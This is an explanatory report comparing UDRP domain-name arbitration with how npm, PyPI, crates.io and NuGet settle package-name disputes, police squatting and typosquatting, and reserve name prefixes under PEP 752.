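In March 2026 WIPO introduced a faster UDRP option, promising a decision within a month. It costs $4,000 for up to five names, and $3,000 of that goes to the panellist. A holder can also pay $2,500 to speed up the rest of an ordinary case. REVERA's *WIPO introduces one-month fast-track for domain disputes* recommends the new option over using the URS and the UDRP one after the other.

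WIPO's expedited service saves time mainly on WIPO's own work, through a dedicated team and a special list of panellists. In GigaLaw's *What I Learned When I Filed an 'Expedited' UDRP Complaint at WIPO*, a lawyer who tried the service found that WIPO moved very quickly on the steps it controlled. But ICANN's rules still give the domain holder 20 days to respond. The service also excludes cases with three panellists, according to WIPO's *Expedited Case Processing*. A squatter could therefore take a case off the fast track by asking for a three-person panel and paying half its cost, or about $2,000, though few people running a throwaway phishing site are likely to do so.

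GigaLaw's *A Faster Option for Resolving Domain Name Disputes Under the UDRP* points out that even a dispute that goes smoothly takes a month, which gives a squatter plenty of time. An agent can look up a squatter's domain name and hand over a password in seconds.

### Caseload and results

WIPO handled 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 and a record. The industry news site Domain Name Wire reports that panels denied 5% of the complaints and the parties settled 15%. The remaining 80% ended in a transfer or cancellation, so complainants won about 94% of the cases that reached a decision.

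WIPO's total includes disputes under some national policies that differ from the UDRP, and other providers hear many cases too. WIPO and Forum, an American provider, together issued 8,236 decisions in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. Across all five UDRP providers, decisions fell very slightly, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. The number of domain names in those decisions fell much more, from 16,909 to 13,739. GigaLaw attributes this partly to a few unusually large cases in 2024. Another cause is that complainants find it harder to see who holds a name, so they can't easily combine several names with the same holder in one complaint.

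Trademark owners have used the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in more than 125,000 cases since 1999, according to WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025). At WIPO alone, they have recovered over 100,000 names in almost 80,000 cases, while panels have dismissed about 7,000 cases.

These numbers show that trademark owners find the procedure worth paying for, but they are weak evidence of whether it deters squatting. WIPO still has a record caseload after 25 years, which may reflect growth in the number of domains as much as any failure of deterrence. The numbers also exclude squatted names that never led to a complaint, either because the owner didn't notice or because $1,500 was too much to spend on one name. A squatter who loses a case gives up only the registration, which often costs a few dollars.

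Squatting has also changed. In 1999 the typical case involved somebody who had registered another party's trademark as a domain name and hoped to sell it. WIPO and ICA say that many abusive registrations now involve typosquatting, fraud and phishing, usually by people who hide their identity behind a privacy service. In theory the procedure still works against them, but they have little reason to defend a name they may have finished using.

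### Is the procedure biased?

The complainant chooses the provider, and critics have objected to this rule since the UDRP's first year. Providers earn fees from complaints, so they have a financial reason to attract complainants, who may prefer the provider whose panellists rule for them most often. Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, made this charge of forum shopping in *Rough Justice* (2000), which found that complainants tended to choose the providers whose records most favoured complainants.

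In *Fair.com?* (2001), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist studied about 3,000 early cases. Complainants won roughly 82% of the time at WIPO and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum (now Forum), but only 63% at a smaller provider, eResolution. They also won 83% of cases with one panellist and 60% of cases with three. The provider appoints a sole panellist, whereas each side has a say in choosing a panel of three. Geist concluded that providers might be influencing results through their appointments. eResolution attracted few cases and stopped handling disputes in 2001.

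The gap between small and large panels could arise without bias, though. Holders have to pay to get three panellists when the complainant wants one, and they are more likely to do so if they have a good defence. Holders with no defence often don't respond. Fair panellists would therefore rule for complainants more often when sitting alone. Differences between providers could also reflect different mixes of cases. A convincing test would compare similar, contested cases assigned to panellists at random, but providers don't assign cases at random.

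The same problem affects the 94% success rate. A fair tribunal that heard mostly obvious fraud could have a similar record, so the win rates alone don't prove bias. But complainants still choose the provider, and providers still appoint most panellists, so the incentive that worried Mueller and Geist remains a good reason to watch the system closely.

A related complaint is that early panellists contradicted one another. Levine, in *How Did a UDRP Jurisprudence Come to be Built*, accepts that some decided cases in their own way until about 2014, but says this became less common as they recognised the need for order. WIPO helped by publishing its first guide to panel decisions in 2005, and released an update in 2026. Consistent decisions are easier to predict, but they can still be too generous to one side.

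Litman objected to the new rules themselves. She thought they would strengthen the assumption that domain names are an extension of trademarks, when most uses of a word have nothing to do with trademark law. In her view, even neutral panellists would be applying a rule that gives trademark owners too much.

Trademark owners can also misuse the procedure. ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* define reverse domain name hijacking as using the UDRP in bad faith to try to take a name from its holder. The panel in the Chain Bridge Estates case found that the complainants had done this. The holder had registered the name while managing the development, and the complaint left out important facts about that relationship. The complainants' lawyers also argued that renewing a domain counts as registering it again, and the panel said experienced lawyers should have known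 this was wrong.

At WIPO, panels have criticised complainants or their lawyers for abuse in about 500 cases, or fewer than one in 100. That could mean that abuse is rare or that panels are reluctant to name it. A finding of abuse carries no fine, and the domain holder can't recover its legal costs through the UDRP. Nor can a complainant who wins against a squatter. The WIPO and ICA team considered making the loser pay but unanimously advised against it because of the practical difficulties, according to WIPO and ICA's *Executive Summary Table of Recommendations* (2025).

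The team concluded that the UDRP works well for clear cases and needs no wholesale revision. WIPO wrote the original proposal and earns fees from the procedure, so its approval alone would be weak evidence. ICA's agreement is stronger evidence, because its members hold large numbers of domains and are often on the other side. But both organizations depend on the present system, and neither represents people who have been deceived by a domain.

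### What falls outside the procedure

For a trademark owner facing an obvious squatter, few procedures are better than the UDRP. Lambert (2026), in *WIPO's Expedited Domain Name Dispute Resolution Service*, observes that an ordinary case can end before the two sides in an English lawsuit have finished exchanging their written claims. Her comparison with full litigation slightly overstates the UDRP's advantage, but the procedure also works when the two sides live in different countries. Providers publish the decisions, and registrars carry them out without having to judge the dispute themselves, so they avoid the position Network Solutions got into in 1995.

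WIPO and ICA limited their review to trademarks and left other kinds of identifier for separate work. ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Recommendations* (2026) proposes one extension, which would give intergovernmental organisations a way to bring disputes and let domain holders challenge the result in binding arbitration. This would not help ordinary internet users, and ICANN makes its policy on phishing and other abuse separately.

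Neither of these special remedies covers package names. The UDRP applies only to domains, and the Senate Judiciary Committee deliberately kept the 1999 act's definition of a domain name narrow. It excluded screen names, file names and other identifiers that no domain registrar or registry had assigned, because it considered them to have little to do with cybersquatting in practice. A company can still bring an ordinary trademark claim over a name on PyPI or npm, but otherwise the registry has to decide what to do.

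The procedure is also poorly suited to names that software registers in bulk. In May 1999 a London computer club tried to take every four-letter domain name still available, using a program to register more than 75,000 of them, starting with aaaa.com and aaab.com. Network Solutions stopped it. Trademark owners could have challenged the few names that matched their brands, one case at a time, but most of the names didn't match any trademark.

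## How do package registries settle who owns a name?

A company that wants someone else's package name usually asks the registry for it. In early 2016 a company called Kik did this, and the dispute broke thousands of unrelated projects.

### The kik and left-pad dispute

Kik, a messaging app company, wanted to publish a package called kik on npm, but a programmer named Azer Koçulu already had one. According to InfoQ (2016), Kik had registered its name as a trademark in many countries. The two sides couldn't agree, and Kik asked npm to step in.

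npm sided with Kik. In its account of the affair, npm said trademark law had played no part in this "editorial choice". Its dispute policy aimed to give users the package they expect, and it believed many people who typed "npm install kik" would be confused to receive code unrelated to an app with over 200 million users. npm offered no figures for this. Most people who use a messaging app never install anything from npm, so the size of Kik's audience says little about what programmers expected.

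npm meant the handover to be harmless. Koçulu's published versions would stay available, and Kik would start from a version number that marked its code as incompatible with his. Instead, on March 22, Koçulu unpublished kik and his 272 other packages without warning. One of them was left-pad, an 11-line function that pads a piece of text on the left.

Thousands of projects depended on left-pad, often through several other packages, and hundreds of installations a minute began to fail. Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an equivalent package under the vacant name as version 1.0.0. Many installations kept failing because popular tools such as Babel relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup, which it had never done before. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

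The dispute over kik had two parties, but a package name also has dependants, the projects that install whatever it points to. Nobody had consulted their developers, and most had probably never heard of the dispute. *A single Node of failure* quotes Laurie Voss of npm, who said Koçulu's decision had set one author's wishes against the wider interests of npm's users. Domains have dependants too, such as the 700 customers with roadrunner.com email addresses, but thousands of packages can depend on one that their authors never chose.

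npm kept its dispute policy and changed the rule on unpublishing. npm announced that once a version was 24 hours old, its author would have to ask support staff to remove it, and they would refuse if removal broke other packages. If every version of a package disappeared, a placeholder would keep attackers from taking the name.

npm (2020) later loosened the rule because unpublishing had become its most common support request. Under the present policy, npm lets authors remove a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. npm can't see private projects that depend on a package, though the download limit probably protects some of them.

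Even an orderly handover carries some risk. In *RFC 2*, Rose (2017) commented on a draft of PyPI's policy and worried that installers would suddenly pick up a different project under an old name. npm's version numbers protect existing projects that accept only compatible updates, but not a person or AI agent that installs the package for the first time after learning its name from an old tutorial.

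### npm's policy today

Under npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy, a package is squatted if it has "no genuine function", and nobody may publish a package simply to reserve its name. An organisation's name is squatted if the organisation publishes nothing within a reasonable time. npm never applies this rule to paying organisations, because they may have private packages and npm won't reveal whether they do. A squatter can keep an organisation name and its scope by paying for a subscription. npm doesn't search for squatted packages, so a name can stay squatted until someone complains.

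Developers can request an npm package name if it is misleading or easily confused with the name of their own company or open-source project. They file a ticket with GitHub, which owns npm. They can't claim a name just because its holder has stopped using it. npm may now also reject an otherwise valid claim if transferring the name would put other users' software at risk.

Trademark owners can also make a separate claim under GitHub's trademark policy. A company in Kik's position could therefore base its case on its trademark, without relying on what npm's users expect.

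### PyPI and PEP 541

PyPI's policy, PEP 541, is much more detailed. Its drafters expected it to be contentious, and the thread *Moving PEP 541 (PyPI's name management policy) forward* raised the possibility of lawsuits from people who disliked a decision. The Packaging Workgroup, a committee of the Python Software Foundation, voted to approve it in March 2018. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, noted that mypy, a tool that finds errors in Python code, had recovered its name this way from an old project whose owner never answered email (van Rossum (2018), in *PEP 541*).

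PyPI treats a project as abandoned only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The maintainers can't reach the owner. They must try at least three times, and they stop after six weeks.
- The project has had no release in the past twelve months.
- The owner has shown no activity on the project's home page, if it has one.

Abandonment alone doesn't entitle anyone to the name. A developer who wants to continue the project must show that they tried and failed to contact the owner, show that they have improved their own copy of the code, and explain why publishing it under another name isn't an acceptable alternative. A developer who wants the name for a different project must show that it already exists and is notable, and that hardly anyone still downloads the old one. The maintainers can still refuse if they have other reservations.

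PyPI also removes projects it considers invalid. Besides squatted names, these include malware, spam, and packages that hide what their code does or infringe copyright or trademarks.

PyPI promises never to reassign a name against the owner's wishes if the owner can be reached. Kik's request would have failed under this rule because Koçulu was answering its messages. But the Python Software Foundation can still transfer a name to settle a trademark claim, and sometimes does so before the owner has replied. The Packaging Workgroup can also reassign a name when a request doesn't meet all the listed conditions.

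For years the bigger problem was getting PyPI to answer at all. In 2023 about 230 requests were open, and a participant in the discussion *Is PEP 541 still the correct solution?* could find none that PyPI had acknowledged in seven months. Others offered to help, but PyPI could not easily accept, because whoever approves a transfer changes what other people's computers install. The foundation's director of infrastructure said name requests ranked last, behind security, outages, maintenance, user support and account recovery. They would stay last even if PyPI hired support staff, the director said, because the developer could always "choose another name".

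PyPI's first support specialist recalls in *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) that name requests were a year and four months behind when she started in July 2024. PyPI (2025) puts the backlog at nine months. Both sources report that staff handled more than 500 name requests in 2025 and had caught up by December, when a first response took about a week. A decision can take longer because the maintainers may spend six weeks looking for a name's owner.

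PyPI's staff are also reluctant to act on suspicion. In the thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, users reported packages with names such as nuumpy and panadas, misspellings of the popular libraries numpy and pandas. A PyPI administrator asked them to stop reporting these as malware, because the packages did nothing malicious. The users replied that a harmless package could turn malicious in its next version. The administrator answered that this is true of every package, and that PyPI can judge only what a project is today. This approach protects honest developers whose package names happen to resemble popular ones, but it also lets a squatter hold a misspelling until it becomes useful.

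### How crates.io came to ban squatting

crates.io is the registry for the programming language Rust, whose packages are known as crates. For nine years its team refused to define squatting. The original 2014 policy, which Rust Blog's *Update on the October 15, 2018 incident on crates.io* (2018) reprints, argued that squatters could get around any mechanical rule. If the registry required content, they would upload random content. If it required regular updates, they would update regularly, and the rule might punish stable packages that needed none. Judging each case individually would lead to mistakes and constant controversy. The team accepted that early users would take the best names, and thought it a good thing that latecomers had to pick more colourful ones.

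Some developers liked this. One participant in the forum thread *Pre-RFC* reserved names for libraries they hadn't written yet. They called this squatting, but saw nothing wrong with it if a usable library followed, and said that under a formal ban they would "probably still do it, but feel bad about it". The makers of Tokio, a popular Rust library, had reserved names beginning with tokio-, some apparently without planning to use them. A participant in *Crates.io squatting* thought this understandable because crates.io had no scopes, so without the reservations anyone could publish a misleading package that traded on Tokio's reputation.

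Opponents thought the team was exaggerating the work involved. One said in the same discussion that writing "don't squat" in the rules and occasionally deleting the worst spam would take far less effort than curating the registry.

In October 2018 a user called cratesio began registering short, common names on crates.io, about one every two seconds. The packages were empty except for a note telling anyone who wanted the name to ask on the registry's own issue tracker. crates.io had no rule against squatting, and the team suspected the user was protesting that policy. It blocked the user within an hour and deleted the packages the same night, citing impersonation and the strain on its servers.

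By 2023 the team had changed its mind. Rust's *crates.io policy update* described name squatting as having reached "unsustainable levels" and borrowed much of its wording from PyPI, GitHub and npm. The new policy took effect that November. It bans trading names for money, as well as packages that exist only to reserve a name "for a prolonged period of time" without any genuine functionality, purpose or significant development activity. Like npm, the team waits for complaints before it acts. It usually gives the author a chance to explain before it deletes a package, but may skip this step in a large squatting attack.

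This was partly a compromise with people who reserve names. Bieniek (2023), in *crates.io Policy Update RFC*, stressed that they could still reserve names to a limited degree and for a good reason. The rule doesn't specify how long is "prolonged" or what makes a purpose genuine, so the 2014 objection still applies: a squatter can add some trivial code and argue about whether it counts. *squatternaut* (2022), a public list of squatted crates, acknowledges the same difficulty and calls its own definition "arbitrary, unwritten, sensible". A vague rule can still be useful against obvious cases. One user in *Absurd find on crates.io* praised the team for acting quickly on earlier reports of squatting.

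In 2024 the crates.io team stopped helping people contact the owners of unused crates because these requests took time and usually failed (Rust, 2024). A developer who can't reach the owner must now choose another name. The registry has become stricter about empty packages, but it does less than PyPI about abandoned ones.

### Filters and prohibited names

Registries can avoid some disputes by refusing a name at registration, for example because it is too similar to an existing one. Since 2017 npm has rejected any new name that differs from an existing package's name only in punctuation. Because react-native exists, nobody can register reactnative or react_native, as npm's *New Package Moniker rules* explains. Developers can still use a rejected name within their own scope.

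The rule followed attacks such as crossenv, a malicious copy of the popular tool cross-env that reached over 700 machines, according to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025). But it left a gap because npm had once allowed capital letters in package names. Researchers later found about 1,900 old packages whose lower-case spellings an attacker could still register. npm has since closed the gap, according to Dark Reading's *Npm Packages Vulnerable to Old-School Weapon*.

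PyPI goes further and checks for lookalike characters. According to a developer's walkthrough of its source code, PyPI removes punctuation from a new name, changes every L and I to 1 and every O to 0, and compares the result with all existing names treated the same way. Both bloom-filter and BloomFilter become b100mf11ter, so only one of them can exist. PyPI then checks whether the new name is a common mistyping of any of the 200 projects that other packages depend on most.

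A broader filter would catch more attacks but also block more honest developers. In *Reduce Typosquatting Harm via Social Distancing for Top PyPI Packages* (jspeed-meyers, 2021), a developer proposed refusing any new name within two edits of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. An edit means adding, removing or replacing one letter, so "reqeusts" is two edits from "requests". Of 40 known typosquatting attacks on PyPI, 18 used names within that distance.

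A PyPI maintainer replied that an earlier alarm based on edit distance had been "far too noisy" even for guiding investigations. Developers like short names, and many legitimate short names are only two letters apart. Another maintainer suggested scaling the limit to the name's length, with one edit for every five letters, rounded up, to a maximum of three. That would still block reqeusts but allow more five-letter names.

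Rust's registry, crates.io, flags suspicious names for people to review. *A typosquatting retrospective* (Harvey, 2024) reports that in the first ten weeks, it checked 6,799 new crates and flagged 106, two of which were malicious. Reviewers found two more by looking at what else the same authors had published, but the name check missed two other malicious crates. If crates.io had automatically refused every flagged name, it would have blocked 104 harmless crates to stop two malicious ones. Two people handled the reviews, about three every two days, which is manageable. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, so the same flagging rate would produce about 2,000 reviews a year there. After almost 18 months, Alpha-Omega, which funds the work, counted four malicious crates that the crates.io check had caught at publication.

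A registry can also keep a list of prohibited names. Since 2017 PyPI has blocked new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, the code that comes with the language. Existing packages with such names could stay, according to LWN. PyPI also blocks names that attackers have used for malware. An administrator can make exceptions. When Python's developers decided to drop the nntplib module from the standard library, a programmer who wanted to maintain it separately couldn't upload it under its own name (Matěj, in *Allow nntplib on PyPI*). Other users suggested asking PyPI's administrators to unblock it.

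Developers can't easily check the list in advance, so a name can look available but be impossible to register. A participant in *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI* had written a way for software to look up prohibited names, but PyPI had not adopted it. Developers can ask PyPI for an exception if a filter or the list blocks a name, but these requests add back some of the work that the filters were meant to save. The filters and the list also rely on names that somebody already knows about, so they may miss a name that an AI model invents.

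### Registries compared with domain arbitration

| | Domains (UDRP) | npm | PyPI | crates.io |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One or three outside panellists | Support staff at GitHub | PyPI's maintainers or the Packaging Workgroup; the Python Software Foundation for trademarks | The crates.io team; the Rust Foundation for trademarks |
| Main grounds | Matching trademark, no legitimate interest, bad faith | Misleading or confusing name, no genuine function, trademark | Abandonment, no functionality, malware, trademark | Prolonged reservation without real use, malware, impersonation, trademark |
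| Remedy | Transfer or cancellation | Transfer, at npm's discretion | Transfer or removal | Deletion; transfer only if the owner agrees |
| Speed | About two months, or one for a higher fee | No deadline in the policy | First response in about a week; up to six weeks to find an owner | No deadline in the policy |
| Appeal | Either side can go to court | None in the policy | Maintainers can refer unclear cases to the Workgroup, which has the final say | None; deletion is permanent |

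The kik dispute could have gone differently under PyPI's rules or the UDRP. npm based its decision on what its users expected and gave the name to Kik. PyPI's ordinary rules would have left the name with Koçulu because he could be reached. A UDRP panel would have asked whether he had chosen it in bad faith, and nothing in npm's account suggests that he had.

### Operator discretion or formal process?

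Operators can act much faster than arbitrators when a package is plainly harmful. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. Deciding who deserves a name is harder, and for years PyPI took much longer to do it than the UDRP. This was partly because UDRP complainants pay for a panellist's time, whereas requests to PyPI are free and had to compete with security work for the attention of a few people. PyPI cleared its backlog within about 18 months of hiring a support specialist, without changing its criteria, which suggests that the rules were not the main cause of the delay.

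Package registry operators also have better information than UDRP panels. They can read a package's code, count its downloads and see which other public packages depend on it. npm can reject a claim solely because of how many people the transfer would harm. A UDRP panel has no reason to consider that number, because none of its three tests depends on it.

But discretion makes it hard for developers to know whether they can keep a name. A programmer who picks an obscure word can't predict whether a company will make it famous, and under npm's 2016 reasoning they could lose the name if one does. Operators also make mistakes. In January 2018 npm wrongly removed a user and blocked all 102 of their packages, disrupting many installations, according to npm's *Incident report* (2018). If crates.io's team deletes the wrong package, its policy offers no basis for reversing the decision. A UDRP panel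 can also be wrong, but it publishes its reasons, and the holder can go to court before the name is transferred.

Registries therefore have a stronger case for discretion when they need to stop a dangerous package than when two honest developers want the same name. A registry could block malware immediately and still give notice, reasons and a second opinion before transferring a working package's name. The delay would rarely hurt the claimant, who can publish under another name in the meantime. A hasty transfer can hurt every project that still installs the old package, and reversing it later can't undo what the new holder's code has already done on machines that installed it.

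## Who should be able to reserve names in advance?

Filters and dispute rules deal with names one at a time, so they are little help to Google, which has 264 packages on PyPI with names beginning google-cloud-. Anyone can register a plausible new name with that prefix, and to stop them Google would have to guess every such name and register it first. Some companies do try this. A participant in the forum thread *PEP 752* found 1,272 empty packages on PyPI that existed only to keep attackers from using a company's names for dependency confusion.

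A registry can instead give one publisher a whole family of names, including names that nobody has thought of yet. Domain names already work this way: the holder of python.org controls every name ending in .python.org. Sunrise periods, by contrast, protect only exact matches. npm, NuGet, crates.io and PyPI have each designed a way to reserve families of package names. The designs differ in who gets a family and in what happens to other publishers' existing packages whose names fall within it.

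### npm gives a scope to everyone

npm has offered scopes since 2014. Because every account comes with one, the holder of @babel reserves every possible name that begins with @babel/ without having to apply or publish anything. About 37% of npm's 4.26 million packages now have a scope.

But holding the @babel scope doesn't reserve names that begin with babel-. In July 2026 npm had 239 packages under @babel/ and 6,099 unscoped packages beginning with babel-. For ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, the figures were 17 and 16,664. Core teams tend to publish inside their scope, while everyone else uses the unscoped prefix. Part of the reason is technical, since ESLint recognises plugins by names that begin with eslint-plugin-.

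### NuGet reviews applications

NuGet introduced prefix reservation in October 2017. A publisher applies by email for a prefix such as "Microsoft." (including the dot). If NuGet approves, it rejects new packages with that prefix from anyone else. Other publishers can keep existing packages with that prefix and release new versions of them, which is called grandfathering. The holder's own packages get a check mark on NuGet's website and in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool.

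The holder can also delegate part of a prefix. For example, Microsoft could let a different account manage "Microsoft.AspNet.". NuGet also offers public reservations, which still let anyone publish with the prefix but give the check mark only to the holder's packages.

NuGet doesn't publish its list of reservations, but Serilog, a library for recording what a program does, appears to have a public reservation. Outsiders write most of its plugins and give them names that start with "Serilog.Sinks." or "Serilog.Enrichers." Only about 6% of the 776 packages beginning with "Serilog." have the check mark, and that figure includes the core team's packages. Outsiders were still adding packages without the check mark in 2025.

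### crates.io relies on who owns the short name

Rust's developers have accepted a proposal, RFC 3243, and are now implementing it. Under it, only the owner of the crate foo will be able to publish foo::bar. The owner doesn't have to apply for this right, and nobody reviews the claim. No existing names need to be grandfathered, because the double colon is new. The existing crate serde_json keeps its name, and serde::json would be a different crate.

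Crates.io gave out its short names years ago to whoever asked first. Each of 166 prefixes is shared by at least 100 crates, and 156 of those prefixes are also the name of an existing crate. Of those 156 crates, 37% had their last release more than five years ago and 20% have had only one version. The owner of the crate async, which had its last release in 2014, will control the async:: namespace, although 844 crates have names beginning with async-. The crates google and aws belong to individuals with no connection to Google or Amazon's cloud business.

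The rule suits projects such as serde and tokio, which own the crates that match their names. If someone else registered a project's name first, the rule gives that person control of the whole family of related names.

### How PEP 752 works on PyPI

Python's developers accepted PEP 752, a standard for prefix reservation modelled on NuGet's, at the end of June 2026. One of its two authors, Jarek Potiuk, helps run Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs. Airflow publishes 154 add-ons with names beginning apache-airflow-providers-. Suppose the project wants to reserve that prefix:

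1. Airflow applies to PyPI. The standard leaves it to each registry to decide who qualifies.
2. If PyPI approves, Airflow receives a grant. It covers the name apache-airflow-providers and every name that adds a hyphen and something more. From then on, only Airflow can obtain a grant for a shorter prefix that contains this one, such as apache-airflow-.
3. When a stranger tries to upload a new package with the prefix, PyPI refuses it with an error.
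4. Several organisations can share a grant, so Airflow could let a partner publish under the prefix too.
5. Strangers' packages that already have the prefix can keep releasing new versions. The standard recommends this exception but doesn't require it.

Airflow had already run into the problem that reserving a prefix would solve. PyPI wouldn't let its developers publish apache-airflow-providers-edge. Participants in the *PEP 752* thread concluded that an outsider had probably uploaded a test package under that name, and that PyPI had then removed it, leaving the name unavailable to everyone. Airflow had to file a name request under PEP 541 and wait. With a grant, it would have applied once for the whole prefix.

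The standard also advises registries to limit the number of hyphens in a reserved prefix, for example to one. That limit would rule out apache-airflow-providers-, one of the standard's own motivating cases.

### Why PyPI didn't copy npm

*PEP 752* (Lev and Potiuk, 2024) rejects scopes for several reasons. Every installer, security scanner and programming tool would need an update to understand them, and older installers couldn't install the new packages. If an organisation changed its name, every package in its scope would have to be renamed. And if PyPI had both @foo/bar and foo-bar, users would have to remember which one they wanted. npm's figures suggest that this last worry is realistic. With prefix reservation, names look the same as before and pip needs no changes.

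A critic in the forum thread *PEP 755* called this a half-measure and argued that companies could pay for proper scopes if they valued them. Others suggested a compromise in which programmers would type @foo/bar and pip would fetch foo-bar, but only after checking that the package belonged to the holder of foo. A pip developer objected that this would break far more than PEP 752 would. The compromise could still be adopted later, because Dustin Ingram, who had the final say on the proposal, wanted it to leave room for scopes.

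Ruby programmers have another option in gem.coop, a server built by former maintainers of Ruby's main package registry. It gives each user or organisation a separate source, such as gem.coop/@yourname. Lev and Potiuk had rejected separate repositories for Python, partly because most projects can't afford to run one. gem.coop avoids this problem by hosting them. But users still have to tell their installer which source to use, and a short command written from memory is likely to leave that out.

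### Two kinds of prefix

In July 2026 PyPI had 912,665 packages, and about 41% of them shared the first part of their name with at least four others. Some of these families have a single publisher, while others are conventions that anyone can follow:

| Names beginning with | Packages on PyPI | Who publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| types- | 1,295 | Almost all by typeshed, a project that describes the data types other packages use |
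| opentelemetry- | 271 | Almost all by OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software |
| google-cloud- | 264 | Almost all by Google |
| apache-airflow-providers- | 154 | Almost all by Airflow |
| django- | 17,450 | Thousands of authors |
| flask- | 2,815 | Anyone who extends Flask, a tool for building websites |
| pytest- | 2,137 | Anyone who extends pytest, a testing tool |

The first four are the examples in PEP 752. Reserving them would block hardly anyone except impostors, because few people other than the publishers use these names. One participant in the *PEP 755* thread objected to the types- example, saying that type-stub packages usually end in -stubs. That may be true of independent authors, but it strengthens the case for granting the prefix, since they don't need it.

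Django is very different. It is one of the most widely used tools for building websites, and people who write extensions for it have called them django-something for more than fifteen years. If the Django Software Foundation obtained a grant for django-, the 17,450 existing packages would keep their names, and their maintainers could still release new versions. But authors add about a thousand new django- packages a year, and PyPI would refuse these from anyone without a share in the grant, even developers who already maintain other django- packages.

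In return, users would gain very little. After five years, about 5,000 new projects would have had to find other names, and the prefix still wouldn't identify the foundation's own work, because thousands of other people would own most of the packages with it. The foundation could share the grant with newcomers, but it would then have to decide which of a thousand applicants a year to let in.

### Why PEP 752 lost its open mode

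Early drafts would have addressed Django's case by letting the holder of a prefix declare it open, so that anyone could publish under it. The registry's data would have marked which packages were the holder's own. NuGet's public reservations work in much the same way.

The authors later removed this mode, citing "insufficient motivation" and arguing that registries could achieve the same thing with ordinary grants. The first reason is odd, because the conventions anyone can follow cover far more packages than the four single-publisher examples. The second is only partly convincing. Django could reserve a narrower prefix for its own packages and leave the rest of django- unreserved, but it would have to rename any official package that didn't fit.

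A participant in another *PEP 752* thread made a better argument against the open mode in 2024. People who heard that Project Jupyter had registered jupyter- might assume that "jupyter-big-wooden-horse" came from Jupyter and install it. An open prefix doesn't block impostors, so its only benefit is the label on official packages, and PyPI already shows when a package belongs to an organisation. Dropping the mode therefore does little harm, provided that PyPI also refuses exclusive grants for prefixes that a whole community uses.

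In the *PEP 752* discussion, some developers saw this danger in prefix reservation generally. One pointed out that Python programmers often name a package after the service it connects to or the package it extends. If PyPI gave Amazon all names beginning with aws-, an independent developer could no longer publish a tool for AWS under an aws- name. Whether PyPI should grant a prefix like this depends more on who already uses it than on Amazon's trademark, and PyPI can count the existing packages before it decides. Several hundred packages from unrelated authors would be a strong reason to refuse, though a single package would not.

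### Who would qualify, and would money help?

*PEP 755* (Lev, 2024), a companion proposal on PyPI's rules for grants, would have let only organisation accounts apply. The requested prefix should be longer than three characters, should not be a common word such as "tool", and should clearly identify its holder. The applicant should already be using it, and there should be evidence that leaving it unreserved might cause confusion or other harm.

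The prefix google-cloud- would have met these criteria. The prefix types- may not have, because "types" is a common word and doesn't identify typeshed. A prefix like django- could also have met most of them. None of the criteria covered how many outsiders were using the prefix, although PyPI would have emailed the owners of existing packages after approving a grant.

Paying organisations would have gone to the front of the queue. Reviewers would also have been more tolerant when a paying company asked for a prefix it wasn't using yet, such as one for a new product. Organisations that didn't pay would have had to be large open-source projects with many packages, universities, public bodies or non-profits. Lev argued that the fees would give PyPI a steady income for support staff, and that PyPI had already vetted paying organisations to some extent.

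PyPI did need the staff, because at one point during the debate it had a backlog of 9,800 requests for organisation accounts. Under Lev's rules, applicants would have needed such an account before they could ask for a prefix. A commenter from the software company Sentry also warned in the *PEP 752* thread that reservations create lasting work, since PyPI would have to deal with prefixes that had gone to the wrong party and holders who had stopped answering. The commenter still thought NuGet's approach was the most reasonable option.

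Many volunteers disliked a paid tier. The first version was much harsher on community projects and would have given them only open prefixes. One participant objected that users would learn to trust google- and not jupyter-, simply because Google had paid. Lev dropped the restriction after Airflow, OpenTelemetry and others asked for exclusive prefixes too.

The remaining version was easier to defend. A company that pays for a quicker decision takes nothing from anyone else if reviewers apply the same test to all applicants. Letting the company reserve names it doesn't use gives it a bigger advantage, because a volunteer with an equally good plan for the same prefix would lose only because the company had money.

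Core Dispatch (2026), a digest of news about Python's development, reports that Lev's proposal was withdrawn between late August and early October, and that PyPI will set the rules in its own policy instead. PyPI doesn't appear to have published that policy yet, so it has a standard for what a grant does but no public rules on who can get one. Whether paying customers will have priority is undecided again.

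Moving such rules out of the PEP process has a precedent. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed limits on deleting packages from PyPI, and was withdrawn in September 2025 because PyPI's usage policies aren't normally part of that process.

Lev's policy ruled out a page listing all grants because it might reveal companies' unannounced products. A critic replied that anyone who wanted to take a piece of the commons should have to do so openly, as trademark applicants do. The later text of PEP 752 does require registries to provide a list of reserved prefixes, which a developer or an agent can check before choosing a name.

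### Grandfathered names and the ClawHub case

Even a prefix granted to the right owner doesn't reliably identify a package's publisher if strangers' older packages keep it. One participant in the 2024 thread complained that a reserved prefix "doesn't actually promise anything about the package". Donald Stufft, who wrote the earlier proposal on dependency confusion, replied that PyPI could either refuse to reserve any prefix that outsiders had ever used, force the outsiders to rename their packages, or block only new packages from outsiders.

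Stufft thought the first option would be too strict when an organisation had 500 packages and a stranger had one. It would also tempt companies to bully or pay that stranger to leave. The second would cause a fight every time, and Stufft considered it wrong in itself. He thought the third, which PEP 752 adopted, would provide "something like 80% of the benefit". That figure is a guess, and the true one must vary a lot by prefix. It could be close to 100% for google-cloud- and close to zero for django-.

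Lev's withdrawn policy would have put a warning sign on the pages of grandfathered packages. This would have helped users tell them apart from the prefix owner's packages, but it would have been hard on honest developers. Someone who had used a name for ten years could have found a warning on their page because a company had applied for the prefix a week earlier.

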